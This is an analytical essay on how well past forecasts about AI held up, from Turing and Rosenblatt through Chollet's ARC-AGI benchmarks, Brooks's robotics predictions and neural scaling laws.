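Turing was right that machines would have 10⁹ binary digits of storage by 2000. That is about 128 megabytes, which was ordinary for a home computer's memory at the time. But his estimate of the storage needed was too low. Llama 3.1 405B contains 405 billion adjustable numbers, which at 16 binary digits each take up about 6,500 times Turing's figure. Storage that doubles every two years needs about 25 years to grow that much, which is how late his forecast was. The match is partly luck, because nobody has shown that a much smaller model would fail. Turing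 was further off about speed. At a thousand operations a second, roughly the speed of computers in 1950, Llama would take about 25 years to produce one word.

His preferred approach was broadly right too, since the successful programs got most of their knowledge from training. But he expected teaching a machine to take about as much work as teaching a child, whereas language models needed as much text as a person could read in thousands of years.

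### The perceptron and the radiologists

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, built one of the first machines that fitted Turing's description. His perceptron had sensors connected at random to a layer of "association cells", and each cell that fired cast a weighted vote for one response or another. Training changed the weights until the machine usually gave the right response. The Mark I version told squares from circles with 99.8% accuracy and could tell the letters X and E apart after 20 examples, according to *The machine that learned too early* (2026).

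Rosenblatt (1958) made fairly careful claims for the perceptron. He predicted that if similar stimuli went with the same response, it would recognise new examples, with accuracy that could get arbitrarily close to perfect given enough association cells. He warned that relationships in space and time seemed to be beyond it. He also criticised rival theories of learning for fitting curves to behaviour and extrapolating them. He instead predicted learning from quantities researchers could measure separately, such as the number of connections per cell, so a wrong prediction would count against his theory.

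The forecasts people remember came from a July 1958 press conference held by the US Office of Naval Research, which was funding the project. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected a machine that would walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious. The first one able to read and write would be ready in about a year and cost $100,000. Later models would recognise people and call out their names. Popular Science's *From the archives* quotes Rosenblatt himself as claiming that it would be possible to build brains that reproduced themselves on an assembly line and were conscious of their existence.

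The one-year forecast failed. A perceptron adjusts only one layer of connections, and backpropagation, a practical way to train several layers, became widely known only in 1986. Even then, researchers lacked the data and computing power to get much out of it. Facebook's DeepFace came close to human accuracy at matching photographs of faces in 2014, 56 years after the press conference. DeepFace and today's language models do learn by adjusting connections, so Rosenblatt was right about a large part of the method. But without a way to train several layers, or the data and computing power to do it well, neither he nor the Navy had any basis for a date. There is still no agreed test for the prediction about consciousness.

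Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to popularise backpropagation, had much stronger grounds for his 2016 forecast. Neural networks had recently become very good at recognising images, and hospitals had huge collections of scans labelled with diagnoses. At a conference in Toronto, Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years. He allowed that it might take ten years, a period that ended in late 2026.

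The radiology profession has grown. Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* in September 2025 that American programmes had offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology that year. Vacancy rates were at an all-time high, and average pay had risen to $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. These increases came even though US regulators had approved more than 700 AI models for radiology.

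Some of those tools are very good. In 2023, Kristina Lång and colleagues reported on a Swedish breast-screening trial of about 80,000 women. Radiologists with AI support found 20% more cancers than pairs of radiologists without it, and had 44% fewer scans to read. But the trial tested radiologists using AI, and Hinton had predicted that AI would be better than radiologists. Mousa gives several reasons why so few hospitals let AI work alone. Most models look for only one or a few conditions, and many are less accurate at hospitals other than the one that supplied their training data. Insurers and regulators also prefer a doctor to sign the report. Radiologists spend much of their time on other work, such as talking to patients and colleagues, and doctors may order more scans when they become quicker to read.

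Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. That is a reasonable defence of his theory, because learning from examples did produce machines that read many kinds of scan well. But it doesn't justify his advice to stop training radiologists, since a doctor who started that training in 2016 would have finished during a shortage. Hinton's mistake was to extend a forecast about a task that a network could learn to a job that included many other tasks.

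### "The Bitter Lesson"

Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist, is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things and adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards it gets. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he turned seventy years of AI research into a general argument. It has roughly these premises:

1. Computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper.
2. Most researchers plan as if the amount of computation were fixed, so they build their own knowledge of a subject into their programs. This helps at first.
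3. Such programs eventually stop improving, and the built-in knowledge can get in the way of using more computation.
4. Search and learning keep improving as computation grows.
5. The world is too complicated for anyone to write down what a mind needs to know about it.

He concludes that over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, general methods that use a lot of computation will win. As evidence, he cites chess, where programs that relied on massive search won, and Go, where search combined with learning from self-play won. He also cites speech recognition, where statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and computer vision, where neural networks replaced hand-designed ways of detecting edges and shapes.

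Sutton chose these cases after he knew how they had ended, and some support his lesson less clearly than he suggests. Simon and Munakata had credited added chess knowledge for much of Deep Blue's improvement in its final year. Within a week of Sutton's essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that people had only moved their ingenuity elsewhere. For example, image-recognition networks work well because people designed them to treat a cat in the left corner as the same thing as a cat in the right corner. Sutton can accept a little of this, since his essay mentions such invariances as an exception, but his lesson rules out less with each exception he allows.

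"The Bitter Lesson" predicts which approach will win, but not when. It implies that if a hand-built system and a general learner compete for long enough, the learner will end up ahead. This forecast has held up well since 2019. Language models passed the Winograd test that year without hand-written rules about trophies or suitcases, while Cyc was still adding rules. People who expected built-in knowledge to win should have found the following years much more surprising than Sutton's readers did.

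"The Bitter Lesson" doesn't say how much computation any particular advance will take, which learning method will work, or what that method should learn from. The last omission makes it unclear whether language models fit the essay's argument. They use enormous computation, as Sutton recommended, but they learn from text that people wrote and put their knowledge into. Many AI researchers cite the essay as a reason to build larger language models. Sutton is doubtful, and told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that it was an open question whether language models were an example of the lesson.

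### Text or experience

Sutton gave his own answer with David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) accept that imitating people can reproduce many human abilities, but argue that imitation alone "likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence across many important topics and tasks". One reason is that high-quality human data is running out. Another is that existing data doesn't contain theorems and inventions that nobody has come up with yet.

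Silver and Sutton's third reason is that companies often train models on human judgements of which answer is better, so a model gets no credit for a good idea that its judges fail to appreciate. They imagine a system that had learned from human thought 5,000 years ago and used spirits to explain physics. To do better, it would have to make predictions and see them fail. They therefore want systems that learn over months or years from the results of their own actions. A health assistant, for example, might learn from changes in a user's sleep and resting heart rate. They predicted that experience would "ultimately dwarf" human data as a source of learning, called the transition imminent, and wrote that existing technology was a good enough foundation for it.

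Silver has since left Google DeepMind to pursue the idea at a new company, Ineffable Intelligence. *Learning from experience* (2026) puts the company's first round of funding at around a billion dollars.

Mathematics provided the best early evidence for their view. DeepMind's AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated about 100 million more by trial and error, using a proof checker to identify which ones worked. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported a simpler experiment, in which it took a language model that had learned only from text and rewarded it for correct answers in the right format, without showing it any worked solutions. The model's score on a difficult American school contest rose from 15.6% to 71%. By late 2026 models trained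 on text and then by reinforcement were contributing to proofs of famous open problems, including the Riemann hypothesis.

Silver and Sutton were right about the direction of AI progress. They had said that human data could not supply new theorems, and the theorems came after companies had added large amounts of reinforcement learning. The leading companies stopped relying on imitation alone, so the record doesn't show that it would have failed, and the claim that it "likely cannot" succeed is hard to refute.

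Both sides were partly right about the route. DeepSeek's model and AlphaProof learned from human text before they learned from rewards, and Turing's remark about the sore child helps to explain why. A model rewarded only at the end of a long attempt learns little more than whether it was right, and if it never succeeds, it learns nothing from the reward. Text lets a model correct its prediction at every word. Once it succeeds some of the time, rewards can improve it further. AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero had learned without human examples, but in board games a program can play against itself at its own level, and the rules always determine who won.

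None of this tests the larger part of the forecast, because mathematics is still a closed problem with precise rewards. A proof checker gives fast, nearly perfect feedback, whereas a health assistant might wait months for noisy feedback. Silver and Sutton admit that earlier reinforcement learning never moved from closed problems with precise rewards to open-ended ones.

### Learning on the job

Patel made a different complaint about language models in a June 2025 essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. He argued that people are useful at work mainly because they pick up context, notice their own mistakes and get a little better every day. A language model starts each session about as good as it was in the last one. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving written notes to the next, who has never played. No student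 would get very far, however good the notes were.

Patel gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could do a small company's taxes from start to finish as well as a competent manager, including chasing missing receipts, and even odds that by 2032 an AI could learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. On the podcast Limitless that summer, he put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 60%. The probabilities for 2032 and 2040 are close because he thought the rapid growth in training computation could not last much beyond 2030, after which progress would depend more on new ideas.

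Patel's theory-based forecast specified the missing ingredient unusually clearly, but he had no measure of how close researchers were to supplying it. He chose the dates by judging how long an insight would take.

He revised them on 13 November 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier that year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was the speed of progress in mathematics. In June, Patel and the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson had discussed why real-world tasks don't fit the artificial environments in which models practise, and whether people would understand an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which arrived a week after his revision.

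Progress in mathematics is weak evidence about whether AI can learn on the job, because a mathematical problem usually comes with nearly everything needed to solve it and requires no knowledge of a particular workplace. Someone who accepted Patel's original argument could have expected fast progress in mathematics and slow progress in accounting. AI research falls somewhere in between, since an experiment gives a measurable result but may take weeks and cost a great deal. If AI can do that research without being able to learn on the job, it may find a way for AI to learn like this, and the gap Patel described in 2025 could be real without causing much delay.

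Patel's change of mind is evidence against his old dates, but weaker evidence than an outcome would be. He may be overreacting to one field, just as he may have overreacted in 2025 to the failures he saw in his own work. The dates he forecast for taxes (2028) and office work (2032) have not arrived yet.

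## Theories that predicted what AI systems could not do

Patel expected somebody to supply the missing ingredient eventually. A limit forecast is the stronger claim that a whole class of system will never do a certain thing, however much its builders improve it.

A forecast that AI systems cannot pass a test rests on two premises, that the systems lack some ingredient of intelligence and that nothing can pass the test without it. A pass proves that at least one premise is false but doesn't show which, so one success usually doesn't force the theorist to abandon the theory. The creators of the Winograd Schema Challenge, for example, gave up the second premise and kept the first. Whether such a move is reasonable depends largely on what the theorist wrote about the test before any system passed it.

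### Skill that nobody can write down

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for RAND, and later in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that experts do not follow rules. A chess master, for example, sees at a glance which part of the board matters and only then works out moves. Anyone who tried to write this skill down as rules would need further rules for when each one applies, and so on without end. Dreyfus thought people avoid this problem because they have bodies, needs and long practice, which make some things stand out as important. Programs that work through explicit rules and separate facts have none of these, so he expected them to do well on small formal problems and to stall on anything open-ended, such as ordinary language.

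In 1965 Dreyfus remarked that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Two years later he lost to Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT. He replied, fairly given his wording, that he had been describing the programs of the day and had never said that computers could not play. In 1972 he put chess among the problems that are too large to search exhaustively, where people rely on a sense of the whole board. After Deep Blue's victory in 1997, he instead treated chess as a closed formal game that brute force could handle.

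Deep Blue won without the intuitive sense of the position that Dreyfus thought chess masters rely on. He may have been right about how masters play, but a theory of how people do a task implies a limit on machines only if there is no other way to do it. Most later forecasts of AI's limits depend on the same assumption.

Dreyfus's predictions about open-ended problems were much better. Cyc was close to an experimental test of his claim, and forty years of writing rules for it did not produce a machine with ordinary common sense. Armstrong and colleagues call his work "very prescient". They write that, by all reasonable measures, the founders of the field should have been more reliable than an outsider like Dreyfus, but that the opposite happened.

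Language models fit one half of Dreyfus's theory, since they acquire skills from examples without anyone writing the rules. By 1992 he had also considered neural networks, and he doubted that one would generalise as people do unless it shared much of the brain's structure and some human needs. Language models count against this half of the theory, because they handle ordinary language well without a body or needs.

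### Combining familiar parts

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn proposed a limit on neural networks. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, a property they called systematicity. A machine that builds thoughts out of symbols has this property automatically, because the same parts fit into either position, but a network might learn one thought without the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that a reliably systematic network must be running a symbol system and is only the hardware for it.

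This argument was about explanation and did not include a test. Thirty years later, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni supplied a test in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018). Their data set, SCAN, pairs about 20,000 commands in a tiny language with the actions they call for. For example, "walk twice" means walking two times. After training on a random 80% of the commands, networks got 99.8% of the rest right. They then trained networks on "jump" by itself and on all the commands that used other verbs, and tested them on combinations such as "jump twice". The best network got 1.2% right.

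By 2023 Lake and Baroni had reduced the error on this test to under 1% using a standard transformer, the design behind language models. They trained it on many small puzzles in which the meanings of words changed from one puzzle to the next, so it could not memorise the meanings and had to learn how to combine them. It still failed when the answers were longer than any in its training. Denny Zhou and colleagues had already dealt with long answers in *Least-to-Most Prompting* (2022), where they gave a language model 14 worked examples and had it break each command into shorter ones. The model got at least 99% of the commands right, compared with 16% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

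Defenders of Fodor and Pylyshyn can point out that both solutions needed help. One team designed a special course of training, and the other showed the model how to divide up the problem and used a small script to expand its shorthand answers. This evidence doesn't refute the original claim that nothing in a network's design guarantees systematicity, but the claim has failed as a forecast of what networks could do. People are not perfectly systematic either. Lake and Baroni's human volunteers got only about 80% of some similar made-up commands right.

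### Marcus's bets

Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks have trouble with abstract rules because they lack symbols that can stand for anything, like x in algebra. He concluded in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, would need other techniques to reach artificial general intelligence.

In 2022 Gary Marcus offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that AGI would not arrive by 2029. He and Ernest Davis proposed five tests, predicting that AI would not be able to follow a film, answer questions about a novel reliably, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, or turn arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer could check. Musk would have won if AI passed three of the five, but he did not take the bet.

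Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, accepted a different bet with Marcus at the end of 2024. It lists ten tasks for AI to do by the end of 2027. If AI can do at least eight, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and if not, Brundage gives $20,000. These odds favour Marcus unless the chance of eight successes is above 91%, so Marcus has committed to much less than his essays suggest. The list includes Pulitzer-standard books, Oscar-standard screenplays and Nobel-standard discoveries, and AI must manage at least one of these to reach eight. A win for Marcus would therefore be weak evidence on whether networks need symbols.

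Neither bet has reached its deadline. The prediction about proofs looks the most likely to be wrong, since the 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to millions of lines of checkable code. However, the prediction covers any proof in the literature, and this is only one.

When language models began to run code as part of their reasoning, Marcus said this vindicated him, because a code interpreter manipulates symbols. He deserves some credit, because he had said that deep learning would need supplements. But in July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, working in ordinary language without tools. If both failures without tools and successes with them count as support for his theory, Marcus needs to specify what a network will be unable to do by itself.

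### Learning about the world from text

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on the form of language cannot, even in principle, learn its meaning. They defined meaning as the link between what people say and what they intend to communicate, which is often about the world outside language. They imagined two people on separate islands who chat over an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in their messages and starts impersonating one of them. It manages small talk, but when the other person reports that a bear is attacking and asks how to fight it off with some sticks, the octopus cannot help because it knows nothing about bears or sticks.

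Bender and Koller tried the bear question and simple sums such as three plus five on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and got useless replies. Their paper appeared in July 2020, a few weeks after OpenAI had announced GPT-3. The writer Gwern Branwen put the same kinds of question to GPT-3 and reported sensible answers. GPT-3 had learned only from text, so a defender can't explain those answers by saying that it was trained on more than form. A defender could argue this about later models, which also learn from pictures and from people's ratings of their replies.

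Bender and Koller's prediction about the bear was testable, and it failed almost at once. They can still reply that giving useful advice is not the same as understanding, because the person facing the bear supplies the meaning when she reads it. That may be correct on their definition, but then no behaviour could count against the claim.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, gave a simpler example on Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022. If someone puts an object on a table and pushes the table, the object moves too. LeCun believed that no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. ChatGPT came out that November and could correctly say what would happen to the object. Nearly all its training text was older than the podcast, so it is unlikely to have copied the answer from discussions of his example.

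LeCun's premise was nearly true, but a model can infer what people leave unwritten from related things that many people do write about, such as spilled coffee, jolted trays and luggage on trolleys. The same is true of Lenat and Marcus's example of breathing cats.

He has since put more weight on the quantity of data. In 2024 he calculated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes in about 16,000 waking hours, roughly 50 times the amount of text data used to train a large language model. This may help to explain why robots are clumsier than children, but it doesn't identify anything a model can't learn from text.

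LeCun also gave a mathematical reason to expect language models to fail. If each word has a probability e of taking an answer permanently off course, an answer of n words stays on course with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. If e is one in 10,000, the probability is 37% after 10,000 words and about one in a million after 138,000. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000 tokens, or pieces of words, on a single puzzle. Long reasoning can work because the errors are often not permanent. The report quotes models that notice a solution breaks one of a puzzle's conditions and look for another solution.

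### Chollet's tests of adaptation

François Chollet, who created the neural network library Keras, has tested his theory for longer than any of these critics. He set it out in May 2017 in *The limitations of deep learning*, a post on the Keras Blog. He described a deep network as a chain of smooth geometric transformations, like uncrumpling a ball of paper. He argued that it works only close to its training examples, so those examples must densely cover the whole range of a task. To land a rocket on the moon, a network would need thousands or millions of trial launches, while people can work out the physics and succeed within a few.

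Chollet concluded that no amount of data would enable a deep network to do anything that requires reasoning, including programming. He wrote that even with a million product descriptions and the code for each product, nobody could train a model to read a description and write the code. This example has proved wrong. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from Chollet's own ARC Prize Foundation, cites coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex as evidence of how well AI can reason.

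His 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defined intelligence as how efficiently a learner turns experience and prior knowledge into skill at unfamiliar tasks. A program that plays brilliant Go after millions of games could therefore be less intelligent than a person who plays decently after twenty. The paper also introduced a test, now called ARC-AGI-1, which consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees about three pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as filling every closed shape with yellow, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, and solving the puzzles takes only concepts that children have by about the age of four, such as objects and simple geometry.

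Chollet wrote that "current machine learning techniques, including Deep Learning" could not meaningfully approach the test. He also suggested, with much less confidence, that a program with human-level scores could do a wide range of tasks that normally require human intelligence. He compared this idea to Newell's hope in 1973 that progress in chess would bring progress in thinking generally.

The limit appeared to hold for five years. Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), says that scores on ARC-AGI rose from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, although GPT-4o was far better at almost everything else. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a language model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation (ARC Prize, *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*). Two people who tried the hidden puzzles had scored 97% and 98%. Chollet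 responded that "all intuition about AI capabilities" would need to change.

His next forecast was more accurate. He expected o3 to score below 30% on a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, and a smart person to score over 95%, according to Maginative's *OpenAI's o3 Sets New Record, Scoring 87.5% on ARC-AGI Benchmark*. The version of o3 that OpenAI released scored about 3%. The foundation introduced the new test with the slogan "Scale is not enough", which is still on ARC Prize's website. The best entry in its 2025 competition scored 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% in December 2026 and that the winner scored 91.25%.

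The slogan was arguably right, because competitors have to run their systems on limited hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard using four modest graphics chips. Several copies of an openly available language model write small programs, test them on the example grids, and pass their solutions to another copy for revision. Frieder attributes the score to many separate improvements rather than a single one.

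ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with short games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. If a typical good human player needs *h* moves to finish a level and the AI takes *a* moves, the AI scores (*h*/*a*)² on that level, with a small allowance for beating the human. An AI that finished every level in four times as many moves as the human would score only about 6%, so an AI with a low score may still have some real ability.

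The foundation published the March scores at launch. The July score comes from Zeng, Wang and colleagues' *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (2026), the September scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December scores from Faisal. In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. A "provider adapter" also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves.

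| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | With provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. As recently as May, the foundation had identified three systematic reasoning errors that kept two leading models below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. It took five years for a system to come close to human scores on ARC-AGI-1, less than two years on ARC-AGI-2, and less than six months on ARC-AGI-3.

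### Tools, practice and redesign

Much of the argument over these results is about harnesses, the programs that people build around a model to organise its work. The foundation found that a harness could raise Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but leave it at 0% on another. It concluded that such gains mostly reflect the skill of the harness's designers. That conclusion is reasonable when the designers have studied the games. Zeng and colleagues got about 99% with a harness that makes a model write each game's rules as a program and test them, but this was on the public games, which anyone can study.

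The provider adapter is different because it contains no hints about the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's scores tripled when its reasoning was preserved and long histories were condensed. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move and had only their own notes would also play badly. Part of the model's apparent failure to adapt was therefore due to losing its earlier reasoning.

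The suspicion that companies train their models for the test is harder to dismiss. OpenAI trained o3 on ARC's public puzzles, which are meant for training. The ARC Prize Foundation thinks later training went much further, because a model can invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and learn from the successes. The foundation noticed that Gemini 3 correctly used ARC's numbering of the colours in its reasoning, although nobody had given it the numbering. The hidden games in ARC-AGI-3 are deliberately different from the public ones, but a company could still have built thousands of its own games for practice, and outsiders cannot check whether it did.

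Under Chollet's definition, a system that needs more experience to reach the same skill is less intelligent. ARC-AGI-3 counts the moves a model makes in a game but ignores everything it practised beforehand, so it measures only part of what his theory says intelligence is. The score also leaves out how much money a run costs. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost nearly $19,000 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while people finish most of the games in a few minutes. Melanie Mitchell, in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, had already stressed Chollet's point that an intelligent system should use little computation on a new task. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) finds that systems with similar accuracy on ARC differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

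Chollet also replied that o3 was a new kind of system. In a passage on Willison's blog, he describes it as "deep learning-guided program search", in which the model's written reasoning serves as the program. His reply has some support. In the Keras Blog's *The future of deep learning* (2017), he expected a new field to develop between deep learning and the automatic writing of programs. The foundation also wrote in 2026 that language models without extended reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1, seven years after its release.

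But Chollet was guessing about how o3 worked. A month later, DeepSeek's model learned to reason at length without a separate search program. Some very small networks are even stronger evidence against the 2017 theory. Chollet had said that deep learning needs a dense supply of examples. CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 parameters, trains from scratch on each puzzle for about 20 minutes, using about three examples, and solves 20% of ARC-AGI-1.

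Chollet's claim that deep learning could not reason was wrong. A narrower claim has held up better, which is that a network will struggle with new problems if it neither reasons at length nor keeps learning during the test. OpenAI's o3 reasons at length and CompressARC learns during the test, so Chollet correctly identified what was missing but was wrong to think that deep learning could not provide it.

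High scores also leave his more hopeful prediction uncertain. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. Faisal reports that a network with 76 million adjustable numbers, tiny by current standards, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2 in 2026, more than the previous year's winner scored on the hidden puzzles. Nobody would expect a network that small to do a wide range of human work. *PotARCin* (2026) therefore asks whether a system that solves a puzzle can also reuse the rule in closely related ones.

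### Mathematics and the charge of recombination

Bender and three colleagues made a related criticism in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). They described a language model as a system that stitches together pieces of language it has seen, according to how likely they are to occur together, without reference to meaning. Mathematics is a good test of this idea because the proof of an open problem cannot already be in the training text.

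In 2026 language models helped prove several famous conjectures. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which mathematicians posed in the 1970s. The conjecture concerns networks of points joined by lines. It says that if no line is the only connection between two parts of a network, some set of loops uses every line exactly twice. Solutions to the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis followed in the autumn.

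If recombination means making something new out of known parts, it describes these proofs but also every proof that people have written, so it doesn't limit what AI systems can prove. If it means staying close to existing texts, these proofs are counterexamples, because mathematicians had read much of the same literature for decades without finding them. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) described earlier models that only predicted text, while today's models have also learned from rewards. That difference is a fair defence of the paper's description, but it doesn't justify applying the description to current systems.

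GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture when it scored under 8% on simple games. Chollet and colleagues had argued in January 2026 that current AI reasons reliably where its training covers the subject well and its answers can be checked, whereas people can reason without knowing much about a subject. Mathematics meets both conditions, so the year's proofs fit this account. GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar games fits it less well, unless OpenAI had trained the model heavily on similar ones.

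According to the same report, machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" were science fiction. The proofs do not settle whether such machines now exist, because people had posed all three problems and Alpöge guided the work on the Riemann hypothesis. According to Faisal, the foundation now accepts that AI can work exhaustively through open problems once somebody has formalised them. That may understate Claude's part in the Riemann proof. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether AI can create new ideas as well as apply known ones.

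### Weaknesses that remain

Memory is the clearest weakness in the late-2026 results. Without the provider adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra loses 30 points on ARC-AGI-3 and Gemini 4 Argon loses 48. Both models can work out a new game but are much worse at deciding which parts of their reasoning to write down for later. Frieder's agents, which compensate by keeping files of the rules they have confirmed and the ideas they have ruled out, scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. No entrant has yet won the $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3.

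Physical skill is the other main candidate for a limit on AI. Rodney Brooks has argued since the 1980s that intelligence arises from a body's interaction with the world. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robots, and space travel, which he reviews every New Year's Day. Many of them say that something will happen no earlier than a given year. Unlike most forecasts of limits, these can be confirmed, if that year arrives and the event has not happened.

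Brooks has been too pessimistic about some things. He expected that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even within a restricted area. Waymo opened one to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024. Remote staff still help the cars when they get stuck, as Brooks has emphasised, but the cars do the driving. Brooks (2017) also noted that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student after a month of classes, a gap that language models have since closed without having bodies. He was describing the state of the field, not setting a limit, but he used the gap as evidence that AI capable of improving itself was a long way off.

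He has scored his own predictions generously at least once. He predicted that the next big thing "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he later counted large language models as fulfilling that prediction, even though they are deep learning.

Brooks's predictions about robots have lasted better. He expects dexterous robot hands to be generally available no earlier than 2030, and a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog no earlier than 2048. In a 2025 essay, he doubted that today's humanoid robots will learn dexterity from videos of people working, because a human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors and a video records nothing that they detect. This resembles LeCun's argument about the table, and it could fail in the same way if robots can infer enough about touch from what they see. It could also fail if companies collect the missing data.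 So far, Brooks's record gives much more support to the view that physical skills need physical experience than to the view that all intelligence does.

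## Forecasts from the view that scale is enough

Critics who described the limits of neural networks were usually thinking of the models of their day, and later, larger models often exceeded those limits. A few researchers who thought scale was enough had expected this. Supporters of scaling had measurements of how neural networks improved as they grew, while Lenat had to guess how quickly Cyc would learn as it grew.

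### Scaling laws

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. If it gave the actual next token probability p, its error at that point is −ln p. The average error over a long text is the model's loss, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of seven is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

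In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu measured how error falls as networks learn from more data in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. Error followed a power law in all four, so each tenfold increase in data cut error by about the same percentage. That percentage ranged from about 15% (an exponent of about 0.07) to 55% (an exponent of 0.35). Better network designs lowered the error but hardly changed the exponent, and no theory explained the exponents' values.

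Jared Kaplan, a physicist, and colleagues at OpenAI followed with *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They found that loss fell as a power law with model size, data and computation, and some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Whether a network was deep or wide mattered much less. Ten times the computation, used well, cut the loss by about 11%. The team also worked out that their formulas had to break down somewhere around a trillion parameters, because the formula for computation would then give a lower loss than was possible under the formula for data.

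Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and combined size and data in one formula:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

- L is the loss at the end of training.
- N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model.
- D is the number of tokens the model trains on.
- E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can know exactly what a writer will put next.
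- A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from the model's limited size.
- B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from its limited training data.
- A, B, a and b are constants that the researchers fit to their results.

Their fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Others have disputed the exact values, as *Large Language Model Scaling Laws for Neural Quantum States in Quantum Chemistry* (2025) notes, but the formula is still standard. The table applies it to two real DeepMind models, Gopher and Chinchilla, and two invented ones.

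| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small example | 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.183 | 0.311 | 2.18 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Large example | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |

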